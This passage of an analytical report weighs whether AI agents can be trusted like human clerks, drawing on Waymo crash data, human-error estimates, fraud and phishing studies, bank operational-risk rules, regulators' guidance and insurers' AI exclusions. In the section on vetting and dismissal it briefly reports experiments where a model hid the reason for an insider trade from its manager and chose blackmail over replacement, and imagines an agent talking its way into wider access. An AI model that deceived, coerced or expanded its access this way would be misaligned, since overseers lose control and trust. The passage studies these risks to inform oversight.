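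Software updates make this harder. Koopman told Zipper that after an update a car could suddenly become "a death machine", and that companies should restart their mileage count after each major update. This is feasible for injuries. Waymo's fleet drove two million miles in about a week in autumn 2025. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have one or two. A fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a week can be enough to catch an update that makes the cars as dangerous as people. For deaths, showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take more than two and a half years at the same pace, even if no one died, and the company could not change the software during that time.

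### Easy roads, empty cars and remote helpers

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, told Zipper that comparing Waymo with human drivers was "not apples to apples", since its cars had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both analyses partly address this by leaving out human freeway driving, but nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human ones. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to show how much this matters, but it could matter a lot for deaths, which depend heavily on speed.

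None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow, so the company's figures and the human ones both leave it out. The comparison is fair for Phoenix, but it doesn't show how Waymo would do in Minneapolis. It doesn't cover freeways either, where Waymo has begun to drive but has too few miles to compare. One of the 78 serious crashes reviewed in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* happened on a freeway, when a driver trying to get around a Waymo hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

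Another complaint is that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes had no occupants. Jang measured the effect among more serious crashes. About 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the crashes with human drivers, but the share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap.

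That is a large correction to the claim that driverless crashes are milder, but not to the claim that they are rarer, because an empty car can still hit things. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

A low average can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. Koopman's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists this "risk transfer" among the things that overall failure rates miss. Cyclists were a possible example in the IIHS study, where Waymo's rate of crashes with them was 1.19 times the human rate, but this came from three crashes and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's larger record, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

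Another problem is that the cars get help from remote staff, such as the assistant whose wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus. Waymo says these staff supply information to the cars, but Zipper describes them as monitoring the cars and occasionally taking the controls. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks no company should call its car safe without explaining the "human babysitting". In reply, Waymo pointed to an audit by the German firm TÜV SÜD, which concluded that its remote assistance met industry standards. The journalist Junko Yoshida objected that nobody outside the company seems to know how many helpers there are for each car.

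None of this changes the crash rate, which was measured while the helpers were at work. But if Waymo doubled the number of cars per helper, the old record would be weaker evidence of how safe the new arrangement is.

Comparing Waymo with the average driver also doesn't show whether it meets the British standard, which is a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, which allows a rough estimate. Even on the fairly severe assumption that careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average, their rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would be 64% lower. This is only a guess, because those percentages are for fatal crashes and may not apply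 to injury crashes.

### What made the proof possible

Five conditions made it possible to show that Waymo's cars beat human drivers. Showing that another machine, such as an invoice agent, beats humans at its job requires some version of each.

1. Driving has a natural unit of exposure. Cars already count their miles, and a mile on a given street means much the same for a person as for a machine. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash, so crash reports without mileage cannot show which system is safer. That is the position with the robotaxis of Tesla and Zoox.

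2. People agree on what counts as harm. A broken leg is the same injury whoever was driving. The researchers had most trouble with dents and scrapes, where companies and human drivers had different ideas of what to report.

3. Somebody had already measured the human rate. The police had been recording crashes, and highway agencies estimating mileage, long before driverless cars needed a benchmark.

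4. Waymo's cars worked in a limited domain. They drove in a few cities and on certain types of road, so researchers could find people doing the same thing in the same places.

5. The law made companies report their crashes, including the embarrassing ones. This did not always work. Cruise failed to report in full a crash in October 2023 in which its car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and NHTSA responded with a consent order. Reporting mileage is still voluntary, and David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

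## How often do trusted employees fail?

Nobody has recorded clerks' mistakes the way the police record car crashes. A company that wants to know how many wrong payments a human clerk will make can rely only on engineers' estimates of human error, reports on data breaches and fraud, and tests in which employers send their own staff fake scam emails.

### Putting a number on human error

People who run nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs need to know how likely an operator is to turn the wrong valve or skip a step. Engineers estimate these probabilities using human reliability analysis. J. C. Williams proposed one widely used method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), in 1985. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) checked it against thirty years of newer research.

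An assessor starts by choosing which of nine general types of task the job resembles most. Each type has a nominal error probability, which is the chance of a mistake when nothing makes the task harder than usual. The assessor then looks for conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure, unfamiliarity or boredom. The original method lists 38 of these, each with a multiplier that gives the most it could raise the probability. Conditions are rarely at their worst, so the assessor also judges what proportion of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. With *E* for a multiplier and *P* for the proportion, the formula is:

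error probability = nominal probability × [(*E*₁ − 1) × *P*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1) × *P*₂ + 1] × …

Suppose entering an invoice is a completely familiar, highly practised task that the clerk does several times an hour. HEART gives such tasks a nominal error probability of 0.0004, which means 4 errors in the company's 10,000 monthly invoices. At the end of the month the clerk has to hurry. The multiplier for time pressure is 11, and the assessor judges that 40% of the effect applies, so the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. This raises the error probability to 0.0004 × 5 = 0.002, or 20 expected errors per 10,000 invoices. If colleagues also keep interrupting the clerk, the assessor adds distraction, which has a multiplier of up to 4. At half strength this gives a factor of 2.5 and raises the expected number of errors to 50 per 10,000.

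These figures depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. If the assessor put time pressure at 20% of its full effect instead of 40%, the 20 errors would fall to 12. The choice of task type matters much more. An assessor could reasonably class invoice entry as a routine, rapid task that takes little skill, which has a nominal error probability of 0.02. The hurried clerk would then get 1,000 invoices wrong instead of 20.

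The evidence behind the multipliers is also thin. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources and found only 180 with usable data on errors. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, but in some cases only because they found nothing new that contradicted the old value. They revised the multiplier for having more people in a team than the task needs on the basis of one new study, of people taking driving tests. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Williams's own consultancy paid for the review, so one funder had an interest in the method's survival.

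Even so, several validation studies found that HEART's estimates broadly agree with known error rates. Bell and Williams are fairly confident about which conditions matter more than others, but they think the size of each effect is still an open question. Time pressure can multiply errors by 11 and boredom only by 1.4, so a manager who doubts both numbers still has good reason to reduce time pressure first.

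### Careless, malicious and taken over

HEART estimates how often people make honest mistakes at a task, but employees can also harm a company through the access it gives them. An insider is anyone, or anything, with legitimate access to what an organisation wants to protect, which would include an AI agent with its own login. A careless insider might email the customer list to the wrong address, while a malicious one might sell it. An outsider can also take over an insider's access, for example by tricking them into typing their password into a fake login page.

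Two large annual studies give figures for all three kinds. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches (confirmed leaks of data to someone unauthorised) in 145 countries. Verizon, a telecoms company that also investigates breaches, combines its own cases with those of almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* estimates what insider incidents cost 354 organisations. DTEX, a security vendor with an interest in high estimates, sponsors the study. The table gives Verizon's shares of breaches next to Ponemon's average yearly costs, as reported in Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*.

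| Kind of failure | Share of breaches, by Verizon | Yearly cost per organisation, by Ponemon |
|---|---|---|
| Careless: mistakes and negligence | nearly 9% | $10.3 million |
| Malicious: deliberate misuse of access | just under 4% | $4.7 million |
| Taken over: an outsider uses stolen credentials | 36% | $4.5 million |

Taken-over accounts are the most common kind of incident in Verizon's figures, while carelessness costs the most in Ponemon's. Verizon counts only data leaks, but Ponemon also counts damage to networks and systems. Verizon's 36% includes cases where criminals bought passwords after an earlier leak, without fooling anyone at the company. In Ponemon's study, the typical organisation had about 14 careless incidents in a year, at an average cost of about $747,000 each.

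The studies also distinguish carelessness from malice differently. In 60% of the breaches that Verizon classes as deliberate misuse, the motive was convenience. A typical offender emails company files to a personal account to work from home. This breaks the rules but isn't meant to harm anyone, and Ponemon would probably call it negligence. Employees who wanted to profit or do damage therefore caused only 1% to 2% of all breaches. Verizon's figure for misuse has halved since the 2024 edition, though partly because different contributors now supply the data.

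People often quote another Verizon figure, that 62% of breaches involve a "human element". This covers mistakes, deception by scammers and the use of stolen passwords, but not deliberate harm. The figure is the share of breaches in which a person played some part, not the chance that a particular employee will cause one. Calculating that chance would require the number of employees at the companies and, ideally, the number of emails, files and logins they handled. Nobody has collected those numbers, which would make it possible to calculate a breach rate, as mileage does for crashes. Another problem with Ponemon's sample is that it includes only organisations that had at least one serious incident that year, so it can show what such incidents cost but not how often an ordinary company has one.

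Verizon's count also leaves out employees who steal money without leaking data. The best source on them is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases sent in by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), who had investigated them between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud went on for 12 months before anyone noticed. In 21% of the cases, the employee used a billing scheme, such as sending the employer invoices from a fake supplier, which an invoice clerk is well placed to try. The median loss from these schemes was $90,000.

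The study includes only frauds that someone discovered and thought worth an examiner's time, so it provides little information about petty theft and none about thieves who were never caught. Its best-known figure, that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, is the examiners' estimate, not a measurement. ACFE's members also make their living investigating fraud. Even if the 5% were exactly right, a company could not use it to work out the chance that its own clerk will steal from it this year.

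### What phishing tests measure

Companies know quite precisely how often their staff fall for phishing messages, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks. Each delivered email is a unit of exposure, much like a mile of driving.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, for eight months. Each month the hospital sent every employee one fake email, using ten different versions over the study. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. In a typical month about 10% of the staff clicked, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. That is close to the 57% (1 − 0.9⁸)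 we would expect if a random tenth of the staff had clicked each month. The people who clicked therefore varied from month to month, rather than being a fixed group of gullible employees whom the hospital could find and retrain.

Some people are much easier to fool than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 test emails that an American research university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of them. People who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. The researchers conclude that most of this gap comes from lasting differences between people.

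Verizon gives a far lower figure, a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 test campaigns. Its data come from companies that sell such tests, and because it reports the median, a minority of very effective emails hardly affects the result. The hospital's figures show that the click rate depends heavily on the choice of email, so an employer could get a rate below 2% by sending the message about the Outlook password.

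Training helped very little. The hospital randomly assigned employees to no training or to one of four kinds, given whenever they clicked. Ho and colleagues found that the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often on average, and that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Security companies sell such training, but this study grew out of the hospital's own effort to improve its programme. The US National Science Foundation supported the study.

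Clicking on a phishing link does not always lead to a breach. When the university's fake emails linked to a form asking for a password, only 3% of recipients filled it in. Staff also reported 5.6% of the test emails as suspicious. In an organisation of 1,000 people, that would mean about 56 warnings to the security team about a single phishing email, and one may be enough to block it for everyone. About 125 people would still click on the link, so sensible firms also filter emails and ask for a second proof of identity at login.

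### Why firms trust people anyway

Few managers would keep a payment system that gave its password to strangers 3% of the time they asked. They accept this failure rate in people partly because they choose whom to hire, but most employees who commit fraud looked trustworthy when they applied. According to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026), 88% of the fraudsters in ACFE's study had shown no warning sign in checks before they were hired, and 4% had a previous conviction for fraud. The checks may still prevent some fraud, which the study can't measure because it leaves out applicants whom employers rejected after a bad check.

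Supervision probably does more. In the ACFE study, the median loss was $84,000 at organisations where managers regularly reviewed accounts and transactions, and $186,000 at those where they did not. Organisations that held surprise audits had losses half as large, and frauds there lasted 8 months instead of 16. The controls themselves surely don't explain all of the difference. Organisations with a written code of conduct also had losses half as large, and it is hard to believe that a code alone has that much effect. About 88% of the organisations had one, so those without were probably careless in other ways too.

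Firms also divide up tasks so that nobody can do much harm alone. One person enters a new supplier, another approves the invoice and a third releases the payment, so a clerk who invents a supplier needs an accomplice. Some employees do collude to get around these controls, and frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person.

Owners and executives caused median losses of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Losses also rose with length of service, from $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years. Firms usually give long-serving employees more access and less supervision because they have had more time to earn trust. A good record therefore gives a firm some reason to trust an employee but little reason to stop checking their work.

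Most employees also have a great deal to lose. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters in the study and referred 54% of the cases to the police or other authorities, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. An honest clerk who keeps making mistakes risks a bad reference or a lost promotion. Nearly all clerks who could empty an account have a strong interest in not doing so, whatever they think of their employer. These threats are part of why firms trust people, but they have no effect on an AI agent.

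Finally, the people around an employee notice when something is wrong. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half the tips came from other employees. ACFE also found that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays. Ordinary mistakes are even easier to catch, because colleagues have made the same ones. An approver who has typed thousands of invoices knows that people swap digits or leave out a decimal point, and looks for an amount that is ten times too high.

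None of these checks is very good on its own. A year is a long time for a fraud to go unnoticed, and ACFE found that more than half of the frauds happened because controls were missing or someone had overridden them. But the checks fail in different ways, and a mistake or a theft usually has to get past several of them before it does serious damage. A firm that trusts its clerk is relying on both the person and the checks, and it would trust the same person much less without them.

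### Which human rate should an agent match?

The human error rate in the parity argument depends on the task. HEART's nominal error probabilities range from 0.55, for an unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, to 0.00002, for responding correctly to a system command with an automated supervisor's help. Even at one hospital, the share of staff who fell for a scam email varied from about 2% to 31%, depending on the email's wording. An agent that makes one mistake in 500 could therefore be far better than people at one task and far worse at another.

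The rate also depends on whether one counts errors before or after the checks. If a second person approves each of the hurried clerk's payments and catches nine errors out of ten, only 2 wrong payments a month go out instead of 20. If the approver is busy and signs half the invoices without reading them, 11 go out, 10 from the unread invoices and 1 that the approver missed.

If a firm replaces the clerk with an agent but keeps the approver, it should compare the agent with the clerk's 20 errors, provided that the approver spots the agent's mistakes as easily as the clerk's. If the agent replaces both of them, it has to match the 2 to 11 errors that now get through. So a vendor that compares its agent with an unchecked clerk hasn't shown that the firm can also save the approver's salary.

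The comparison also depends on which clerk is used as the standard. The office equivalent of Britain's careful and competent driver is an experienced clerk with enough time, who by HEART's estimate makes 4 errors a month instead of 20. Employers do not usually have such a clerk at the end of the month, so a firm could fairly argue for either number, but it should say which one it is using.

For most office work, nobody has measured these rates. Some errors never come to light, since a supplier who gets paid twice may not mention it. A company could measure its own rate by having someone recheck a whole month's invoices. If the recheck found 20 errors in 10,000 invoices, the true error rate could still be between about 0.12% and 0.31%, because 20 is a small number to estimate from. The person rechecking would also need to see the payments as the clerk entered them, before the approver corrected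 any, and would still miss a few errors.

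## What follows from treating agents as an operational risk?

Banks expect staff such as payment clerks to make mistakes, and they manage the resulting losses systematically. A bank records what errors and thefts have cost it, estimates how often losses of each size will happen, and buys controls where they cost less than the losses they prevent. It also holds capital, shareholders' money that can absorb the losses of a bad year. If agents fit into this routine, a firm can use them without proof that they never fail. That would extend premise 1 of the parity argument from people to machines.

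Bankers call this operational risk. The usual definition comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international rules on bank capital. Operational risk is the risk of losing money because a process, a person or a system failed, or because of an outside event such as a robbery or a flood. It includes fines and legal settlements, but not damage to the bank's reputation or losses from a bad strategy.

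The committee sorts these losses into seven types, and some losses caused by agents are easy to classify. Data entry errors and the misoperation of a model or system belong to the same type, so an agent's misread digit would be grouped with a clerk's typing mistake. Theft is harder to classify. A loss counts as internal fraud if it comes from an act intended to defraud or to get around the law or company policy, and if at least one "internal party" took part. If an agent breaks a company rule to finish its task, whether the resulting loss counts as internal fraud depends on whether the agent can intend anything and whether it is a party.

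### Expected losses and rare large ones

The expected loss is the average amount a firm should plan to lose in a year. For simple errors, it is the number of transactions times the error rate times the average cost of an error.

Suppose a team of clerks handles 100,000 invoices a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at a cost of $500 per error. The firm's expected loss is 100,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $50,000 a year. The firm then brings in an agent that makes half as many errors per invoice. Because the agent is fast and cheap, the firm gives it a million invoices a year. The expected loss rises to 1,000,000 × 0.0005 × $500 = $250,000 a year, five times the loss with the clerks.

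The right comparison depends on where the other 900,000 invoices came from. If clerks in other offices used to pay them, with the same error rate, clerks' errors on the whole million would have cost $500,000, and the agent saves $250,000. If the invoices are new because the firm has started paying bills for other companies, the firm should ask whether that business earns more than the $225,000 of errors that comes with it.

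The loss per invoice, 50 cents for the clerks and 25 cents for the agent, corresponds to a crash rate per mile and is the right figure for deciding who does the job better. A manager who reports to the board that the error rate has halved also needs to report the total loss, because the board needs it to decide how much money to set aside and how much to spend on controls.

Controls cost money too. If a person needs a minute to recheck an invoice, rechecking a million takes about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for about ten full-time employees. At $50,000 each, the firm would pay $500,000 to prevent at most $250,000 of losses. It would do better to recheck only the largest invoices. If the top 5% account for 60% of the losses, rechecking them would cost about $25,000 and could prevent most of $150,000 in losses. A firm can therefore reasonably accept errors it knows about, whether people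 or machines make them.

Expected loss describes ordinary years well. If the clerks make about 100 unrelated errors a year, their total will nearly always fall between $40,000 and $60,000. But suppose there is also a 1-in-20 chance each year that the agent sends a single $2 million payment to a fraudster. That adds $100,000 to the expected loss, but on average the firm loses nothing to such fraud in 19 years out of 20 and $2 million in the other. The firm can pay for ordinary errors out of its income. It needs capital or insurance to cover the $2 million loss, or a control that makes such a payment impossible.

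Rare losses are also the ones a firm can learn least about from its own experience. By the rule of thumb that applied to deaths on the road, a firm would need about 60 years without such a payment to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 20 years. A fraudster could also deceive a clerk into making the payment, but large banks must keep ten years of loss data, so they have some idea of how often their employees make such mistakes.

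### How a loss changes a bank's capital

For large banks, the Basel rules turn that record into a capital requirement. The starting amount, *B*, depends on the bank's income and the size of its business. The rules then take 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years, *L*, and multiply *B* by

ln(*e* − 1 + (*L* / *B*)^0.8)

This multiplier is 1 when *L* equals *B*. A bank with heavier losses must hold more capital, and one with lighter losses may hold less.

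In one of the committee's examples, a bank has a *B* of €5.37 billion, so average losses of €358 million a year would give it a multiplier of 1. If an agent then causes a single loss of €100 million, the ten-year average rises by €10 million, *L* rises by €150 million, and the bank has to hold about €44 million more capital until the loss drops out of the record ten years later. An agent's failures therefore raise the requirement, but only after they have happened. National supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, in which case the loss has no effect on the requirement.

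The loss record is a poor tool for comparing agents with clerks because banks normally leave out any loss below €20,000 and must treat all losses with one root cause as a single event. Suppose clerks make 100 unrelated mistakes at €500 each. The bank loses €50,000, but none of the mistakes is recorded. If an agent loses the same amount by misreading one supplier's bills 100 times, the bank has to record the loss. An analyst who relied on the record would wrongly conclude that only the agent made mistakes.

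### Vetting and supervising an agent

Banks manage the financial side of the risk. Personnel security, the practice of protecting an organisation from the people it trusts, deals with who gets access and who watches them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply it to AI. Paul Martin used to run the British government body that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer studies AI and cyber security at the Alan Turing Institute. They had outlined the idea in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security institute. RUSI's journal published a revised version of *I'm Sorry Dave* that October.

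They define an insider more narrowly than this report does, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition also fits AI if one replaces "person" with "entity". They divide protective measures into those taken before an organisation grants access, those taken afterwards, and "foundations" such as governance and culture, which support both.

The parallel between AI agents and employees is weakest in the checks made before either is given access. An employer checks an applicant's identity, criminal record, education, past jobs, debts and associates. Martin and Mercer concede that none of these checks maps directly onto an AI system, so they offer analogies. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. A model's developer and country of origin are a little like an applicant's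 nationality. An AI system has no criminal record, but a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep a register of wrongdoing by AI systems.

The comparison with a CV is fair partly because the seller writes it, a point Martin and Mercer don't stress. Most convicted fraudsters had clean pasts, which suggests that vetting doesn't work very well for people either, so a weak parallel here matters less than it seems to. Agents even have an advantage, because a firm can test them far more thoroughly. Models are "endlessly patient", as Martin and Mercer point out, so a firm can run thousands of tests on one, while no applicant for a clerk's job would process 10,000 sample invoices before the interview.

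Supervision carries over better to agents. Firms already use software that flags unusual behaviour on their networks, such as an employee suddenly downloading the whole customer list, and the same software can watch an agent's account. Employees tend to accumulate access when they change roles and nobody cancels their old permissions. Agents could do the same, and Martin and Mercer imagine one that persuades its manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't otherwise do its work. As a substitute for colleagues who notice that something is wrong, they propose having models from different vendors check one another's output.

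Most known human insiders turned against their employer after they joined. An agent might also change after deployment because it meets new data, an attacker interferes with it, or well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions until it no longer behaves as it did when the firm approved it ("prompt-rot"). So the firm would have to vet an agent again after each upgrade, although it rarely vets a clerk more than once.

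The comparison between AI agents and employees is weakest on motives. Martin and Mercer judge trustworthiness by four qualities: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think all of these except benign intentions apply reasonably well to AI. Firms deter their staff from stealing by making them fear detection, but with AI, Martin and Mercer would direct the warning at outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate an agent. They add that it is unclear whether an AI system can be accountable in any meaningful sense, and that nobody agrees who should be accountable instead.

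They also expect a bad agent to be harder to catch than a bad employee. It works faster, its training data may have included every published insider case, and its strangeness may make its behaviour hard to read. This is plausible, but they do not test it. Their handful of cases come mostly from experiments, such as one in which a model traded on an insider tip, although its instructions made clear that management disapproved, and then hid the reason from its manager. They accept that such cases have explanations that don't involve an intention to deceive. They argue by analogy and call the evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy". The paper gives firms a good checklist but doesn't estimate how much any of the measures would reduce their losses.

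### Removing it

Martin and Mercer do not separately discuss dismissal, a further stage that a personnel department would expect. Their journal article comes closest when it mentions a test, contrived by their own account, in which a model chose to blackmail its user rather than accept replacement.

In an ordinary office, the obstacle to removing an agent is more mundane. A firm can switch an agent off completely if it knows which accounts the agent used, whereas a dismissed clerk keeps everything learned on the job. But somebody then has to do the agent's work. The firm whose agent handles a million invoices would need ten times its old team of clerks, and it may have let even that team go. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) therefore lists both a complete shutdown and a gradual handover from the agent to people.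 A firm that can do neither has less power over its agent than over any of its employees.

### What the supervisors decided

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities around the world, but its recommendations are not binding. It published that document as a draft in June 2026, when many firms were already using agents. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), 52% of the financial firms in a Cambridge survey were using agents, although more than half of those were only running pilots.

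The FSB's draft came close to endorsing the comparison with employees. It suggested that as firms use more agents, they should adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Some of its advice on payments would suit a clerk equally well. Firms could require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, and keep an audit trail. But the FSB also suggested keeping agents away from payment systems altogether and having a person carry out the transfer, a restriction that would stop most payment clerks from doing their jobs. It also suggested that firms monitor the approvers and investigate anyone who always agrees with the agent.

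Four months later the FSB dropped the phrase from the final version. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported on 15 October that the FSB instead advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents bring. It now asks for clear, risk-based triggers that require an agent to seek approval, and for more intensive oversight where the risk is higher.

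The FSB kept the methods that firms use to control staff but rejected the suggestion that the agent is a kind of staff. It accepts something like premise 1 of the parity argument for agents, but its reason for dropping the phrase is close to the usual objection to premise 4.

American supervisors avoided the question of what an agent is. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk but left out generative and agentic AI, according to *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* in the National Law Review. In June, Stanley (2026) explained in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators thought the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance, and argued that banks still had to face its risks.

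On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that closely matches the operational-risk approach. OCC (2026) tells them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI can create or increase operational, compliance and credit risks that the bank already manages, and the bank should measure and control it within those categories.

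The OCC also wants examiners to rate an agent by what could happen if it fails and how much it is allowed to do without a person, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether an action can be reversed, and that payment agents are among the systems likely to attract closer attention. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, so its effect will depend on how examiners use it.

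Outside certifiers offer some help. The FSB's draft mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that requires a third-party audit for certification. But the audit covers how a provider governs its AI, and the FSB warns that such tools generally don't address the particular risks of a financial firm. A bank could buy an agent from a certified provider and still connect it to its payment system in a dangerous way.

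### What insurers will cover

Insurers' judgments about AI are useful evidence because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. Until recently, most of their policies didn't mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that such policies might still cover it. For example, a cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a policy for technology companies' errors might pay for a software failure. Insurers are now adding terms about AI, sometimes to cover it explicitly but more often to exclude it.

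The best-known exclusion is optional wording that came into use in January 2026 and removes coverage for generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, wrote it because insurers asked for it, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to LaPorte's (2026) opinion piece *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, which names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the companies with approval.

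These exclusions matter less for the invoice agent than the headlines suggest. General liability insurance covers injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation in an advertisement. A payment to the wrong account is not one of them. Jones Day (2026) points out that the standard exclusion is optional and that cyber, property and other policies may still cover losses involving AI.

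The exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 could hurt more. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes it as "absolute". It removes the insurer's liability for the use or development of AI from policies covering directors, professional errors and the duties of people who manage others' money. If a clerk at an accounting firm pays a client's bill to the wrong supplier, the firm's errors policy may cover the loss. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, a policy with this exclusion would not, so the agent would be a greater risk to the firm even if it made errors at the same rate as the clerk.

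An insurance exclusion can also affect a bank's capital requirement. The Basel rules let banks subtract insurance payments from the losses they record, once the money has arrived. Without cover, the bank records the full loss, which can raise the requirement for ten years.

Insurers may exclude agents because the risk is hard to price, rather than because they think agents are worse than people. Suppose an insurer expects between one and ten of every 1,000 firms with payment agents to claim $1 million in a year. To break even, it must charge each firm between $1,000 and $10,000. If it charges the lower price, it may lose a lot of money, and if it charges the higher one, its customers may leave. Excluding the risk is then sensible, even if agents would turn out to cause fewer claims than human clerks. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because it had claims from 25 million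 miles of driving, but nobody has a comparable record for invoice agents.

Some insurers see a business opportunity in the same uncertainty. One expert quoted by Carrier Management (2026) expects that some will cover AI for an additional premium instead of excluding it. The insurance newsletter article *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) counted six large insurers that had filed exclusions by April and two specialist agencies at Lloyd's of London that were selling cover for what the others dropped. So agents can be insured at some price. But a premium would be only a rough guide to how often agents fail, because the insurer also charges for its uncertainty about the failure rate.

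### Too little history

Operational-risk methods need a loss history, and agents barely have one. The Basel rules require ten years of good data, or five in exceptional cases, but five years ago no bank had today's kind of AI agent paying its invoices. The Basel Committee notes that loss data are most relevant when they are clearly linked to the bank's current technology, so a bank's existing data on clerks and older software are a poor guide to losses from agents.

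Waiting will not entirely solve this, because the agent keeps changing. A firm can assume that next year's clerks will make much the same errors as this year's, but an agent's vendor may replace the underlying model in the meantime. The FSB warns in its final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The OCC recognises that checking such a system once may not be enough, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Koopman has the same worry about software updates in cars, but Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week, which lets it start a new count after an update, and a firm's agent has no comparable volume. Pooling many firms' records would help with ordinary errors, but less with rare ones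 if the firms all use the same model and it fails at all of them together.

The definition of operational risk excludes damage to reputation. If people do forgive machines less readily than humans, a bank could calculate that its agent costs less than its clerks and still lose more customers over the agent's mistakes than over the clerks'.

But much of the routine works without any history. A firm that has no idea how often attackers will deceive its agent can still limit what they gain. It might require a person to approve any payment above $10,000 and let the agent send no more than $200,000 a day in total to accounts it has never paid before. If someone reviews those payments every morning, even an attacker who controls the agent can steal only about one day's limit. The bank's systems have to enforce both rules, because an agent under an attacker's control could ignore its instructions.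 Calculating the expected loss helps little in choosing these limits, because the firm needs to know only how much it can afford to lose.

The firm can also produce some of the missing data itself by having the agent propose a payment for each invoice for about ten weeks, while the clerks continue to make the actual payments. That would cover about 20,000 invoices. If the agent got 10 of them wrong, the firm could be 95% confident that the agent's true error rate was below the clerks' one in 1,000. The trial would provide almost no evidence about the one payment of $2 million, and the firm would have to repeat the trial after every major update.

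## How reliable are agents now?

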